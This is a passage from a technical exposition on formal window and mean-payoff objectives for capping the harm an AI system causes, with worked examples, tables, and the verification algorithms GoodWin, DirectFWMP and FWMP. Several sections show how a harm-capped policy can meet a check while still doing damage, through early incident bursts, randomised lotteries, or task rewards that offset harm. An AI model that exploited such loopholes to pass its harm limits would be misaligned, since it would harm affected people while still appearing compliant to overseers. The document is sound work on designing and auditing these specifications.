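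Lotteries of this kind are a normal result of optimisation. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that when every policy has finite expected payoffs, a policy can obtain any achievable combination of d expected payoffs by picking at random among at most d + 1 non-random policies at the start and following the chosen one forever. In their example, a commuter wants a better than 90 percent chance of arriving on time and an expected journey of under 27 time units. No non-random policy achieves both, but a lottery between two of them does. An AI system that maximises usefulness under a cap on expected harm may likewise choose at random at the start between a useful but harmful mode and a safe one.

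A reviewer can check for this by looking at the groups of states where the runs of a finite-memory policy end up for good. Almost every run that ends in a given group has the same average harm. The policy meets the cap almost surely if every group it can reach has an average of at most c. It meets the expected cap if the mean of these averages, weighted by the probability of ending in each group, is at most c. The two tests differ only if the system can enter more than one group, so irreversible choices and events deserve the most attention.

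An objective can also combine the two. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies how to maximise an expected payoff among policies that satisfy a probability requirement. For an AI system, that could mean maximising expected usefulness among policies that keep average harm at or below 0.01 with probability 0.999.

Requiring every possible run to meet the cap, including runs of probability zero, is stricter than requiring it almost surely. Any system with some risk of an incident at every step fails the stricter requirement, for the same reason that no floor on its running total is certain to hold. This makes the requirement too strong for most AI systems.

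### Averaging over runs before taking the limit

Wang and Si first take the expected average over n steps and then its lower or upper limit as n grows. Brázdil and colleagues take the limit for each run first and then the expected value. The order can change the result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the doubling blocks begin with a clean block or a harmful one. At every step the payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected average is always 0, and so is its limit. But in every run the average keeps swinging between −1/3 and +1/3, so the expected lower limit is −1/3 and the probability that a run passes the strict test is zero.

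If payoffs stay within fixed bounds, taking the lower limit on each run and then averaging across runs is at least as strict as averaging first. The most demanding version that a system with some unavoidable risk can still meet requires the lower limit of the payoff to be at least 0 on almost every run.

### What these choices do to early harm

As the first section showed, a finite opening stretch doesn't change the lower or upper limit of a run's average, so it also doesn't change the probability of meeting the cap or the expected value of either limit. The same holds if we take the expectation before the limit, because an opening of k steps changes the expected average at step n by at most k/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

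The policy with the initial burst of 1,000 incidents therefore passes every version. The choice of limit matters for harm that recurs, as in the growing blocks, and for harm that falls on only some runs, as in the coin toss. To constrain the first 1,000 hours, an objective needs something other than a limit over the whole run, such as a window within which the payoffs must recover.

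## Window objectives and which of them bind from the first step

A window objective sets a deadline for making up for harm. After an incident, the sum of the payoffs has to return to 0 within a limited number of steps, whereas a long-run average allows any amount of time. The literature has four versions, and only one sets a numerical limit on the harm a system may do in its first hours.

### From "eventually" to "in time"

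Verification researchers first added deadlines to simpler requirements. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a server granting every request. A server that takes a century over each request still satisfies it. Finitary liveness adds a finite bound on the wait. As Bruyère, Hautem and Randour (2016) recount in *Window parity games*, researchers made the same change to parity games, where some states act as requests and others as answers, and in a logic called Prompt-LTL. Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to payoffs, with a negative payoff as the request and later positive payoffs as the answer.

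Bruyère and colleagues point out that an objective without time bounds is robust to small changes in the model, while a deadline counted in steps depends on how finely the model divides time. If a designer shortens the step in the running example from an hour to a minute, the cap has to drop to 0.01/60 and the deadline has to be 60 times as many steps to keep the objective's meaning the same.

### The good window and the four objectives

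A window opens at every step of a run and closes at the first step where the payoffs since it opened sum to at least 0. A clean step has a payoff of +0.01, so its window closes at once. An incident has a payoff of −0.99, so if 99 clean steps follow, its window closes after 100 steps in total.

Let S(i, k) = wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ be the sum of k payoffs starting at step i. A run has a good window of length ℓ at its start if S(1, k) ≥ 0 for some k between 1 and ℓ. Since w = c − h, the average harm over the first k steps is then at most c. Chatterjee and colleagues build four objectives from this condition. In the table, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

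| Objective | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed, DirFix(ℓ) | ∀i ≥ 1 ∃k ≤ ℓ: S(i, k) ≥ 0 | Every window closes within ℓ steps |
| Fixed, Fix(ℓ) | ∃j ∀i ≥ j ∃k ≤ ℓ: S(i, k) ≥ 0 | From some step j on, every window closes within ℓ steps |
| Direct bounded, DirBnd | ∃ℓ ∀i ≥ 1 ∃k ≤ ℓ: S(i, k) ≥ 0 | Every window closes within ℓ steps, for some ℓ that nobody states in advance |
| Bounded, Bnd | ∃ℓ ∃j ∀i ≥ j ∃k ≤ ℓ: S(i, k) ≥ 0 | From some step j on, every window closes within ℓ steps, for some unstated ℓ |

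Let MP be the set of runs that meet the long-run cap. Then

DirFix(ℓ) ⊆ Fix(ℓ) ⊆ Bnd ⊆ MP and DirFix(ℓ) ⊆ DirBnd ⊆ Bnd ⊆ MP,

where ⊆ means that every run that meets the objective on the left also meets the one on the right. Gaba notes that all these inclusions are strict in general. Fix(ℓ) and DirBnd do not imply each other, because Fix(ℓ) states a length but ignores the start and DirBnd does the reverse.

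The inclusion in MP holds for both the strict and lenient readings of the cap, because from step j on, the running total never falls more than a fixed amount below its value at step j, and that amount divided by n tends to 0. The policy with doubling blocks, which passed the lenient test in the previous section, fails all four objectives because its windows keep getting longer.

A window may close at any point up to the deadline ℓ, so a longer deadline is never harder to meet. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the definition partly for this reason.

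### Only the oldest open window matters

Windows have the inductive property. If the window that opens at step i first closes at step j, then every window that opens between them has also closed by step j. For any step k after i and no later than j, the payoffs from i to k − 1 have a negative sum, since otherwise the first window would have closed before k. The payoffs from i to j have a sum of at least 0, so subtracting the first sum from this one shows that the payoffs from k to j have a positive sum.

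A run can therefore be checked in consecutive blocks. The first block starts at the first step, each block ends when its sum reaches 0 or more, and the next block starts one step later. The run meets DirFix(ℓ) exactly when no block is longer than ℓ. Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2020) use this in *Life is Random, Time is Not* to build a model that records only the age and sum of the oldest open window. They note that without the inductive property the model would have to track all open windows in parallel, and its size would grow exponentially with ℓ.

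### What windows add to a long-run average

A power plant that must supply 10 MW on average could run at 240 MW for one hour a day and supply nothing for the other 23. Gaba and Guha (2025) use this example in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* to argue for window objectives, which could require 10 MW in every hour.

They also give a sequence whose bad stretches grow without bound: −1, +1, then −1, −1, +1, +1, then three of each, and so on. The running total returns to 0 after each round. The average within round n is lowest after its n bad payoffs, when the total is −n after n² steps, so the lowest average is −1/n. This tends to 0, so the mean payoff is 0. But the window that opens at the start of round n stays open for 2n steps, which is longer than any given ℓ once n exceeds ℓ/2. The sequence therefore satisfies neither Fix(ℓ), for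 any ℓ, nor Bnd.

With a cap of 0.01, the equivalent policy causes n incidents in a row in round n and then runs without incident for 99n hours. Round 100 starts after 495,000 hours, or 56 years, and begins with 100 consecutive incidents. Because so many hours have already passed, this burst raises the average harm only to 0.0102. The policy satisfies the long-run average cap even though later rounds begin with bursts of 1,000 and 10,000 incidents, but it violates a window objective.

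A window objective limits how long a loss lasts as well as how large it is, so a run can also fail one when its excess harm stays small. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the system moves between two states, and an opponent controls the second. Payoffs of −1 for moving to the second state, 0 for each step the opponent makes the system wait there, and +1 for moving back produce the behaviour they describe. The running total is always 0 or −1, so the mean payoff is 0. But if the opponent makes the system wait one step on the first visit, two on the second and so on, the windows grow without limit and the bounded objective fails.

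The opponent has to keep letting the system go, because if it made the system wait forever, every later payoff would be 0, every later window would close at once, and the run would meet even Fix(1). The run would still fail the direct objectives, because the window from the first step would never close.

In a version by Brihaye and colleagues, a coin toss decides at each step whether the wait continues. The system waits infinitely often, and each wait has some chance of lasting longer than any given ℓ. With probability 1, the waits therefore exceed every bound infinitely often, so the probability of meeting the bounded objective is 0, although every run has a mean payoff of 0.

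A policy that can stay strictly below the cap avoids this difficulty, at least against an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some policy in a finite game keeps average harm below c by any positive margin, then some policy also closes every window within a fixed number of steps, starting from the first step. They use a memoryless policy for which every cycle the opponent can force has a positive sum. A long enough stretch contains enough of these cycles to make up for any loss along the way.

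### Three of the four objectives leave early harm unlimited

The standard window objectives, fixed and bounded, are prefix-independent, like the mean payoff. Both apply only "from some step on", and that step can be arbitrarily late. A policy that causes 1,000 incidents in its first 1,000 hours and none afterwards meets Fix(1), the strictest fixed objective, because every window that opens after hour 1,000 closes immediately. It would still meet Fix(1) if it caused a million incidents first. Replacing a long-run average with a standard window objective therefore does not protect the people affected in the first weeks.

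Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that has only one possible run. One payoff sequence that fits their description is +1, −1, followed by −1, +1 repeated forever. Every window that opens from the third step on closes within two steps, so the run meets Fix(2). The window that opens at the second step never closes, because its sums alternate between −1 and −2, so the run fails both direct objectives whatever the window length.

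The direct bounded objective does count the start, and it requires the system to make up its early harm eventually, but it sets no deadline. If a run has 1,000 incidents and then none, the first window closes at hour 100,000, more than eleven years after the start, and the run meets DirBnd with a window length of 100,000. After a million incidents, the first window would take about 11,400 years to close, and the run would still meet DirBnd. A run fails if it never makes up the harm, for example if it has the same 1,000 incidents and then one every 100 hours, so that its running total stays near −990.

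When outcomes depend on chance, the window length that works can differ from run to run. Adapting an example from Brihaye and colleagues, suppose a system causes an incident every hour until a coin lands heads, and none afterwards. A run with k incidents needs a window length of 100 × k. Almost every run has some length that works, but no single length works for all of them.

They call the direct bounded objective "not well-behaved" and leave it out of their main results. In one of their examples, a policy has to make up a loss by repeating a gamble that pays +1 or −1. At even odds, the policy can succeed with probability 1 by gambling until the sum is back to 0 and then stopping, but it needs unlimited memory to track how far behind it is. If the chance of losing is 0.6, it may never recover. So whether the objective is achievable can depend on exact probabilities, which nobody knows for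 a deployed AI system.

The next table applies the objectives to five policies, with a cap of 0.01 and a stated length of 1,000 hours.

| Policy | Long-run average | Fix(1,000) | Bnd | DirBnd | DirFix(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 incidents in a row, then none | Met | Met | Met | Met, with ℓ = 100,000 | Failed |
| 1,000 incidents in a row, then one every 100 hours | Met | Met | Met | Failed | Failed |
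| Incidents at square-numbered hours (1, 4, 9, …) | Met | Met | Met | Met, with ℓ = 9,800 | Failed |
| n incidents, then 99n clean hours, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | Met | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 10 incidents in a row, then none | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

### The limit that the direct fixed objective sets

DirFix(ℓ) limits the harm in every stretch of a run. Take any m consecutive steps. The window that opens at the first of them closes within ℓ steps, and the harm in it is then at most c times its length. Start a new window at the next step, and repeat until a window closes at or after the m-th step. The last window opened no later than the m-th step, so the windows together cover at most m + ℓ − 1 steps, and the harm in them is at most c times that number. Harm is never negative, so the harm within the m steps can't be larger:

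harm in any m consecutive steps ≤ c·(m + ℓ − 1).

The cap by itself would allow c·m over those steps, so the excess is never more than c·(ℓ − 1). Setting m = 1 limits severity, since no single step may cause harm greater than ℓ·c. Both limits are tight, because a step with harm of exactly ℓ·c followed by ℓ − 1 harmless steps has payoffs that sum to 0.

Because of the severity limit, the objective forbids every incident at ℓ = 99. An incident lowers the total by 0.99, and the 98 clean steps left in the window raise it by only 0.98. At ℓ = 100, the objective permits an incident every 100 hours. The table shows the most that DirFix(ℓ) permits in the running example.

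| ℓ | Largest harm in one step | Incidents in the first 24 hours | Incidents in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 97 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 107 |

These figures hold for every policy in every model. The earlier floors on the running total depended on the model and the policy's memory, and under them even a memoryless policy in a 50-state model could cause 136 incidents in its first year. Under DirFix(1,000), the first-year limit is 97.

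The objective also excludes rare disasters that a long-run average allows. An accident as bad as 10,000 ordinary incidents needs a window of a million steps, or 114 years, so any shorter ℓ forbids it. But the same ℓ limits both the size of a burst and the size of a single harm. With ℓ = 1,000, ten ordinary incidents in one day are acceptable, and so is one accident as bad as all ten together. A designer who wants to allow the ten incidents but forbid the accident has to add a separate limit on the harm of any one step.

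Ten incidents on the first day use up the allowance for the whole window. If an eleventh happened before hour 1,001, the first window could close at hour 1,100 at the earliest, which is too late. A limit on the running total alone would be less strict. By hour 500 the total has recovered from −9.9 to −5, so a floor of −9.99 would allow another incident.

The ten incidents can still come soon after earlier ones. A system can cause nine incidents, run cleanly for 891 hours until the window closes, and then cause ten more. That is 19 incidents in 910 hours, the most the formula allows for a stretch of that length.

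### Clean steps do not build up credit

If the running total must stay at or above zero, a system that has gone ten years without an incident can then cause 884 in a row. Under DirFix(1,000), it can cause ten, the same number as on its first day.

The limit doesn't grow, because a window counts only what happens after it opens. A clean step's window closes at once, and its +0.01 doesn't count toward later windows. The first incident then opens a window whose sum starts at −0.99, whatever came before. For the same reason, the run that starts +1, −1, −1 fails the direct objectives. Its running total never falls below −1, but the loss measured from the second step is 2, because the +1 from the first step is not included.

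The direct objectives are closed under suffixes, as Gaba notes, so a compliant run stays compliant when its start is cut off. An auditor who starts watching a system in its sixth month can therefore apply the objective from that point without knowing the earlier record. The auditor may miss an earlier breach but will never report a false one.

### A breach shows in the log

An auditor can prove from a finite log that a system has violated DirFix(ℓ) by finding one window that stayed open for ℓ steps, but no finite log can prove that it has violated a long-run average. Brihaye and colleagues use this to turn DirFix(ℓ) into a safety objective on their enlarged model, where the forbidden states are those in which the oldest window has reached age ℓ with a negative sum.

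An auditor often doesn't have to wait that long. No step has a payoff above c, so a window can't close in time once the harm in it exceeds ℓ·c. With ℓ = 1,000, a system that causes an incident in each of its first eleven hours breaks the objective at hour 11. To apply the rule, a monitor needs only the age of the oldest open window and the total harm since it opened.

A drawback of DirFix(ℓ) is that once a run violates it, no continuation can repair the violation, so the objective no longer distinguishes careful continuations from reckless ones. Requiring Fix(ℓ) as well helps, because a run can still satisfy Fix(ℓ) after violating DirFix(ℓ).

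As with floors on the running total, any breach that the model allows has a positive probability. Gaba cites a result of Brihaye and colleagues that meeting DirFix(ℓ) with probability 1 is therefore the same as meeting it on every possible run.

Suppose incidents happen independently with probability 0.0001 an hour, a hundredth of the cap, and ℓ is 100. A second incident within 99 hours of the first breaches the objective, and this happens after about 1 percent of incidents. The system averages 0.88 incidents a year, so the chance of a breach is about 0.9 percent a year. If the probability of an incident is 0.005 an hour, half the cap, a breach follows 39 percent of incidents.

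Over an endless run, both systems are certain to break the objective infinitely often, so they also fail Fix(100). The same is true for every other ℓ, although breaches become much rarer as ℓ grows. Both systems meet the long-run cap with probability 1. For a system whose risk never falls to zero, a window objective is useful only with a stated period and an acceptable probability of a breach during that period.

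### Windows of an exact length

*Stability in Graphs and Games* (Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, 2016) uses a different kind of window, for systems that should not fluctuate, such as a video stream that has to arrive neither too slowly nor too quickly for its buffer. A window-stability objective requires the average over each window of exactly W steps to lie between a lower limit μ and an upper limit ν. The windows start at checkpoints D steps apart, where D divides W. If D is 1, a window starts at every step, and if D equals W, the windows don't overlap. The requirement applies from the first checkpoint, at the start of the run, so early harm counts.

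For harm, the natural lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is c. With W = 1,000 and D = 1, a system can cause at most 10 incidents in any 1,000 consecutive hours, while DirFix(1,000) allows 19. The exact version is strictly stronger, because a window whose average harm over exactly 1,000 steps is at most c has closed by the end of those steps.

But a longer exact window isn't always easier to meet. A system that causes one incident every 100 hours meets the limit for W = 100 but fails it for W = 150, because some 150-hour stretches contain two incidents and average 0.013 per hour. Under DirFix, by contrast, a run that meets ℓ = 100 also meets ℓ = 150.

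If windows don't overlap, incidents can cluster around a boundary without breaking the limit in either window. With W = D = 1,000 and a limit of 10 incidents per window, a system can cause 10 at the end of one window and 10 at the start of the next, which makes 20 in a row. A quota per calendar month has the same weakness.

A loosely worded definition of DirFix leaves the same gap. Brázdil and colleagues summarise the windows of Chatterjee and colleagues as a division of the run into consecutive stretches of at most a given length, each with a good enough average. If the system can choose where to divide the run, one valid stretch can be 990 clean hours followed by 10 incidents, and the next can be 10 incidents followed by 990 clean hours, so the objective would allow 20 incidents in a row. To match DirFix, each stretch has to end as soon as its sum reaches 0.

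Brázdil and colleagues also consider a softer requirement, an upper limit on the long-run variance of the rewards. This variance is a long-run average, so a finite opening stretch doesn't change it. They show that meeting the limit can require a policy that switches between two completely different modes of behaviour less and less often.

### Why benefits must not offset harm

The bounds for DirFix(ℓ) depend on no step having a payoff above c. The proof limits the harm in a closed window to c times the window's length, which is true only if nothing else adds to the sum. A designer who wants one score for the whole system might break this condition by adding a reward for useful work.

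Suppose each completed task adds 1 to the payoff, so that w = c + b − h, where b is 1 if the system completes a task in that hour and 0 otherwise. A system that completes one task and causes one incident every hour has an hourly payoff of 0.01 + 1 − 1 = +0.01. Every window therefore closes in one step, and the system meets DirFix(1), the strictest window objective, while causing 8,760 incidents a year.

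The benefits can also come after the harm. With ℓ = 1,000, a system can cause an incident in each of its first 505 hours and then complete a task in each of the next 495. The incidents lower the total by 505 × 0.99 = 499.95, the tasks raise it by 495 × 1.01 = 499.95, and the window closes exactly on time. Without the reward for tasks, the system could have caused at most 19 incidents in those 1,000 hours.

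If a step can earn up to B in benefits, the limit on harm in m steps becomes (c + B)·(m + ℓ − 1). With B = 1, this limit exceeds one incident per hour and so excludes nothing. Even with B = 0.1, it permits eleven times as much harm per step as before. A smaller ℓ doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces only the ℓ − 1 term and the system earns new credit at every step.

The same thing happens if harm can be negative, for example if the score gives the system −1 for each accident it prevents. A system that prevents many accidents could then cause nearly as many. Adding several kinds of harm together is safe, because each can only lower the payoff.

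There is a case for counting benefits against harms, since some useful activities carry unavoidable risks, and a medical treatment can hurt a patient it cures. A designer can allow for this in the harm function by scoring the net effect on the same person at the same step, as long as the score never goes below 0. A window adds up numbers over time without tracking who was affected, so a benefit to one person on Thursday can cancel an injury to another on Monday.

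Chatterjee and colleagues allow several payoffs at once, each with its own windows, which need not close at the same step. They suggest this for a server with two types of request, where each type should get acceptable waiting times within a reasonable period. For an AI system, one payoff can be c − h and another can be the number of completed tasks minus a required minimum. Extra tasks then improve only the second payoff and can't close a window that an incident has opened in the first. Computing a policy is considerably harder with several payoffs than with one.

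Brázdil and colleagues keep output and harm separate in the same way. In their example, a factory has to make 1,500 to 1,800 gadgets a week and at least 50 computer chips every hour, while its waste may not exceed 500 kg in any 12 consecutive hours. Making more gadgets or chips doesn't raise the limit on waste.

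## Computing a policy that meets a window objective

Policies for a fixed window length are easier to compute than policies for a long-run average, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. For fixed windows and one payoff, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the window length. It consists of three nested procedures. GoodWin finds the states from which a policy can close one window in time. DirectFWMP calls GoodWin repeatedly to find the states from which a policy can close every window, as the direct objective DirFix(ℓ) requires. FWMP solves the prefix-independent objective Fix(ℓ) by calling DirectFWMP and adding one step that doesn't use the payoffs.

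### Closing one window

GoodWin computes a number Cᵢ(s) for each state s and each i from 1 to ℓ. This is the largest sum of payoffs that the policy can be sure of reaching at some point within the next i steps. With one step left, C₁(s) is the highest payoff on an arrow out of s if the policy chooses there, and the lowest if the opponent does. With more steps left, an arrow from s to s′ with payoff w is worth the larger of w and w + Cᵢ₋₁(s′), because the sum can peak after that arrow or later. So

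Cᵢ(s) = max or min, over all arrows s → s′, of max{w, w + Cᵢ₋₁(s′)},

with the maximum where the policy chooses and the minimum where the opponent does. The policy can close a window that opens at s within ℓ steps exactly when C_ℓ(s) ≥ 0.

Take a system with two states, A and D, a cap of 1 unit of harm per step, and ℓ = 3. The only arrow out of A leads to D and causes 9 units of harm, so its payoff is 1 − 9 = −8. The only arrow out of D is a harmless loop with payoff +1. At D, the best sums within one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3. At A they are −8, −7 and −6, so A fails for ℓ = 3. Each extra step adds 1, so the window that opens at A closes only if ℓ is at least 9.

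The formula above differs from the one first published, which used the best sum after exactly i steps. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2025) shows that the older formula can reject a state from which the policy wins. In its example, ℓ is 3 and the first step has payoff −1. The opponent then chooses between a branch with payoffs −1 and +3 and a branch with payoffs +2 and −2. The window closes after three steps on the first branch and after two on the second, so the policy always succeeds. But the sums it can guarantee after exactly one, two and three steps are −1, −2 and −1, so the older formula rejects the state.

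### Closing every window

A policy might close one window only by moving to a state from which it can't close the next. DirectFWMP therefore removes every state that fails GoodWin, along with every state from which the opponent can force the run into a failing one. It then runs GoodWin again on the smaller game, because some of the remaining states may have relied on a removed state. It stops when a round removes nothing.

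From any surviving state, the policy follows the choices that produced the numbers Cᵢ until the sum reaches 0, then starts again. By the inductive property, windows that opened in between have also closed by then, so the policy meets DirFix(ℓ) from the first step.

The first published version of this procedure also had an error. It deleted the failing states but kept the states from which the opponent could force a visit to them. Deleting a state also deletes the arrows into it, so an opponent's state with one harmless arrow and one arrow to a failing state then looked safe. Doyen and colleagues give a five-state game with ℓ = 2 in which the old version wrongly accepts such a state. A verifier built from the 2013 text could therefore certify a system that an opponent can push into a breach.

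A now has a second, more careful route, with an arrow of reward −1 to a new state B and an arrow of reward +1 from B to D. GoodWin compares the two routes as follows.

| Steps allowed | Best sum from D | Best sum from B | From A, straight to D | From A, through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −6 | 1 |

Going through B brings the sum back to 0 after two steps, so A passes at ℓ = 3. The direct policy goes through B because the arrow to D would leave the window open too long.

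### Where early harm gets in

FWMP starts with the states where DirectFWMP succeeds and adds every state from which the policy can force the run to reach one of them. Verification researchers call the enlarged set an attractor and build it in rounds. A state where the policy chooses joins if at least one of its arrows leads into the set, and a state where the opponent chooses joins if all of its arrows do. FWMP then deletes the attractor from the game and repeats the procedure on the rest until there is nothing more to add.

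The attractor depends only on which arrows exist, not on their payoffs. This is correct for Fix(ℓ) because the objective ignores any finite opening stretch, and play reaches the good states in finitely many steps. In the game without B, DirectFWMP accepts only D, and FWMP immediately adds A, as it would even if the arrow to D had a payoff of −8 million.

When B is available, A already passes the direct test, so the policy that FWMP computes takes the careful route, although a policy that goes straight to D would also meet Fix(3). This protection disappears where no route meets the direct objective. Suppose the arrow from B to D is worth −3 instead of +1. The careful route now loses 4 and the route straight to D still loses 8, but neither recovers within three steps, so both A and B fail the direct test. FWMP adds A in the first round because A has an arrow to D, and the usual construction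 sends the policy along that arrow. The policy loses twice as much as necessary because losses on the way to D don't affect the choice of route. A designer could choose the least harmful route instead and still meet Fix(3).

The policy computed by FWMP does have a limit on its early harm. On the way into an attractor's target, the policy gets closer with every step, so it never visits the same state twice. An opponent can later push the run out of the region that FWMP found in one round, but only into a region found in an earlier round. If there are k rounds, this happens at most k − 1 times. The steps on the way in and the pushes together number at most |S| − 1, because each region also contains at least one state that belongs to neither route. Each such step lowers the running total by at most W, the largest absolute payoff. Between them the policy follows the direct objective, under which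 the excess is at most c·(ℓ − 1) in each region. Over the first n steps,

total harm ≤ c·n + (|S| − 1)·W + k·c·(ℓ − 1).

With 50 states, harm of 0 or 1, a cap of 0.01, ℓ = 1,000 and one round, this policy's excess over the allowance is at most about 58.5 incidents. Under DirFix(1,000), the bound is just under 10. If a single accident can be as bad as 10,000 incidents, the middle term of the policy's bound alone rises to 490,000. The objective Fix(1,000) does not by itself guarantee the policy's bound.

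### How much the policy and its opponent must remember

A policy for the direct objective has to track how soon its window must close. Doyen and colleagues prove that a counter with ℓ values is enough, so the policy never records the sum. The counter goes down by one at each step as long as the policy can still guarantee a sum of at least 0 from the current state within the remaining steps. If it can't, the earlier window must already have closed, because otherwise the computed choices would not have led to this position, and the counter resets to its full length.

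For ℓ = 1,000, ten bits of memory are enough, however large the harms are. An earlier published bound grew with the largest payoff. The new bound is almost exact, because some games require ℓ − 1 memory values. In these games, the opponent chooses a loss of i and brings the policy to a junction with i steps left. Only the i-th path from the junction makes up for that loss in time, so the policy has to remember i.

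Opponents may need memory too. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game with ℓ = 3 in which the opponent repeatedly chooses between two loops. One gives payoffs of +1, −1 and the other gives −1, −1, +2. If the opponent repeats either loop forever, every window closes in time. If it alternates between them, the run repeatedly contains three payoffs of −1 in a row and fails. A team that tests an AI system by repeating one attack at a time could therefore pass a system that fails when the attacks alternate. The memory an opponent needs can grow with the size of the model. Doyen and colleagues construct games with |S| states in which the opponent needs at least (|S| − ℓ + 3)/2 memory values, and prove that |S|·ℓ values are always enough.

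### Running time and the longest useful window

GoodWin processes each of the |E| arrows once for each number of steps up to ℓ, which takes |E|·ℓ arithmetic operations. DirectFWMP calls GoodWin at most |S| times, and FWMP calls DirectFWMP at most |S| times. In a model with 50 states, 200 arrows and a window of 1,000 steps, GoodWin takes 200,000 operations, the direct objective at most 10 million, and the prefix-independent objective at most 500 million, which any laptop can handle. Each operation takes time proportional to V, the number of binary digits in the largest payoff, so FWMP runs in time O(|S|²·|E|·ℓ·V).

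In a game against an opponent, then, the direct objective is the cheaper of the two to solve.

The computing time grows with ℓ itself, so a very long window could be a problem. But beyond a certain length, a longer window can't help. With whole-number payoffs, Chatterjee and colleagues show that if some policy can meet the bounded objective Bnd, which leaves the length open, then some policy can meet Fix(ℓ) with

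ℓ = (|S| − 1)·(|S|·W + 1).

For 50 states and W = 99, as in the running example after multiplying by 100, this length is 49 × 4,951 = 242,599 hours, or nearly 28 years. It comes from the argument that deletes cycles: a stretch this long contains at least (|S| − 1)·W cycles, and if each gains at least 1, together they offset the most that the remaining steps can lose. Cycles with a sum of zero need a separate argument, which uses the highest value the running sum reaches on the cycle.

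A designer who asks whether some window length works should not expect a quick answer in general. With one payoff, this bounded problem is in NP and in coNP, like the long-run average problem, and a fast algorithm for it would also solve the long-run average problem. The proof of the second claim adds a small amount, less than 1/|S|, to every payoff. The policy can secure an average of at least 0 in the original game exactly when it can meet the bounded objective in the adjusted game. The policy needs no memory, but the opponent may need an unlimited amount to keep windows open for longer and longer.

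### Several caps and hidden states

With several payoffs, the algorithm has to track each payoff's windows separately. Chatterjee and colleagues enlarge the model so that each state also records, for each payoff, the sum in the oldest open window and the time left to close it. If harms are counted as incidents, with a cap of 0.01 and ℓ = 1,000, there are at most about 10,000 combinations of incident count and time left for each cap. A model with 50 states can then grow to about 500,000 states with one cap, 5 billion with two and 50 trillion with three.

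Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem with a fixed window length is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth on every input. This holds even with two payoffs if the weights can be large, and with weights of −1, 0 and 1 if the number of payoffs can grow. With a short window, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

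The policy may also need exponential memory. In another of their games, the opponent makes a series of two-way choices, each causing a loss on one of two measures. The policy later faces the same series and must make the opposite choice each time to repair the loss. It must remember the whole series, so 20 choices require 2²⁰ (about a million) memory values.

With several payoffs, the problem is much harder if the window length is left open. Chatterjee and colleagues show that no primitive-recursive algorithm can solve this version, called the bounded problem. Primitive-recursive functions are those that a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include exponentials and towers of exponentials, and the time needed to solve the bounded problem outgrows all of them. Chatterjee and colleagues do not settle whether any algorithm exists, and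 they note that the required window could be extremely long. A specification with several caps should therefore state a window length for each.

All of these algorithms assume that the policy sees the current state. An AI system often doesn't, since it can't observe a user's intentions or damage that surfaces later. In games where the policy sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether the policy can guarantee a required long-run average. *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) proves that some window objectives remain decidable in these games.

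### When chance replaces the opponent

In an MDP, the question changes from whether a policy can meet the objective to how probable it can make success. For the prefix-independent objectives, the method uses end components. An end component is a set of states in which the policy can stay forever and can travel from any state to any other with probability 1. No chance move made inside the set can lead out of it. Whatever the policy does, the run almost surely ends up staying in one end component forever, as Gaba and Guha recall.

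That leaves two tasks. The first is to decide which end components are good, meaning that the policy can meet Fix(ℓ) with probability 1 once it is there. A component is good if it contains a state from which the policy could close every window in time, without leaving the component, even if an opponent chose the outcomes of chance. The policy can reach that state with probability 1 and then play as it would against the opponent forever. If there is no such state, then from every state in the component there is some probability that a window will stay open too long. If the policy stays in the component forever, this happens infinitely often with probability 1. The second task is to reach the good components with the highest possible probability, which linear programming solves quickly. Only this task depends on the exact probabilities.

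Like the attractor, the second task does not account for harm. Suppose one route leads to a good component with probability 0.951 and causes 1,000 incidents, while a harmless route leads there with probability 0.95. The algorithm chooses the first. Harm can also occur inside a good component. The faulty system described earlier, which recovers only after passing 20 checks in a row, causes two million incidents on average before it recovers, yet it meets Fix(1) with probability 1, the best possible result.

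In an MDP, the direct objective takes more computation than the prefix-independent one, the reverse of the order in games. Brihaye and colleagues find the highest probability of meeting DirFix(ℓ) on their enlarged model, which tracks the oldest open window. The number of possible sums in that window can be exponential in the number of digits used to write the payoffs. They show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, while the prefix-independent version with a fixed window takes polynomial time. In *Expected Window Mean-Payoff*, Bordais, Guha and Raskin (2019) found the same difference for expected values. They compute the expected value of the prefix-independent version in polynomial time, and prove that the direct version has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals PSPACE, which most researchers doubt.

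Suppose that 30 chance moves in a row each cause one of two harms, that all the harms have different sizes, and that the policy then chooses between a safe and a risky way to close its window. The difficulty is that the right choice depends on the exact sum of the harms, which can take up to 2³⁰ values. A policy for the prefix-independent objective can be computed quickly because that objective ignores harm on the way to the good components. The computation needs only probabilities for the route there, and it needs payoffs only inside the components, where the result depends only on the game against an opponent.

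The hardness result is not an obstacle in two common cases. The first is when a policy must meet DirFix(ℓ) with probability 1. The policy then has to meet the objective on every run, so the designer can treat chance as an opponent and run DirectFWMP. The second is when harm is a count of incidents, because few sums are then possible. With the 500,000 states calculated above and four actions in each, finding the policy most likely to avoid a breach in its first year takes 8,760 sweeps and about 17.5 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

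### Opponents and chance together

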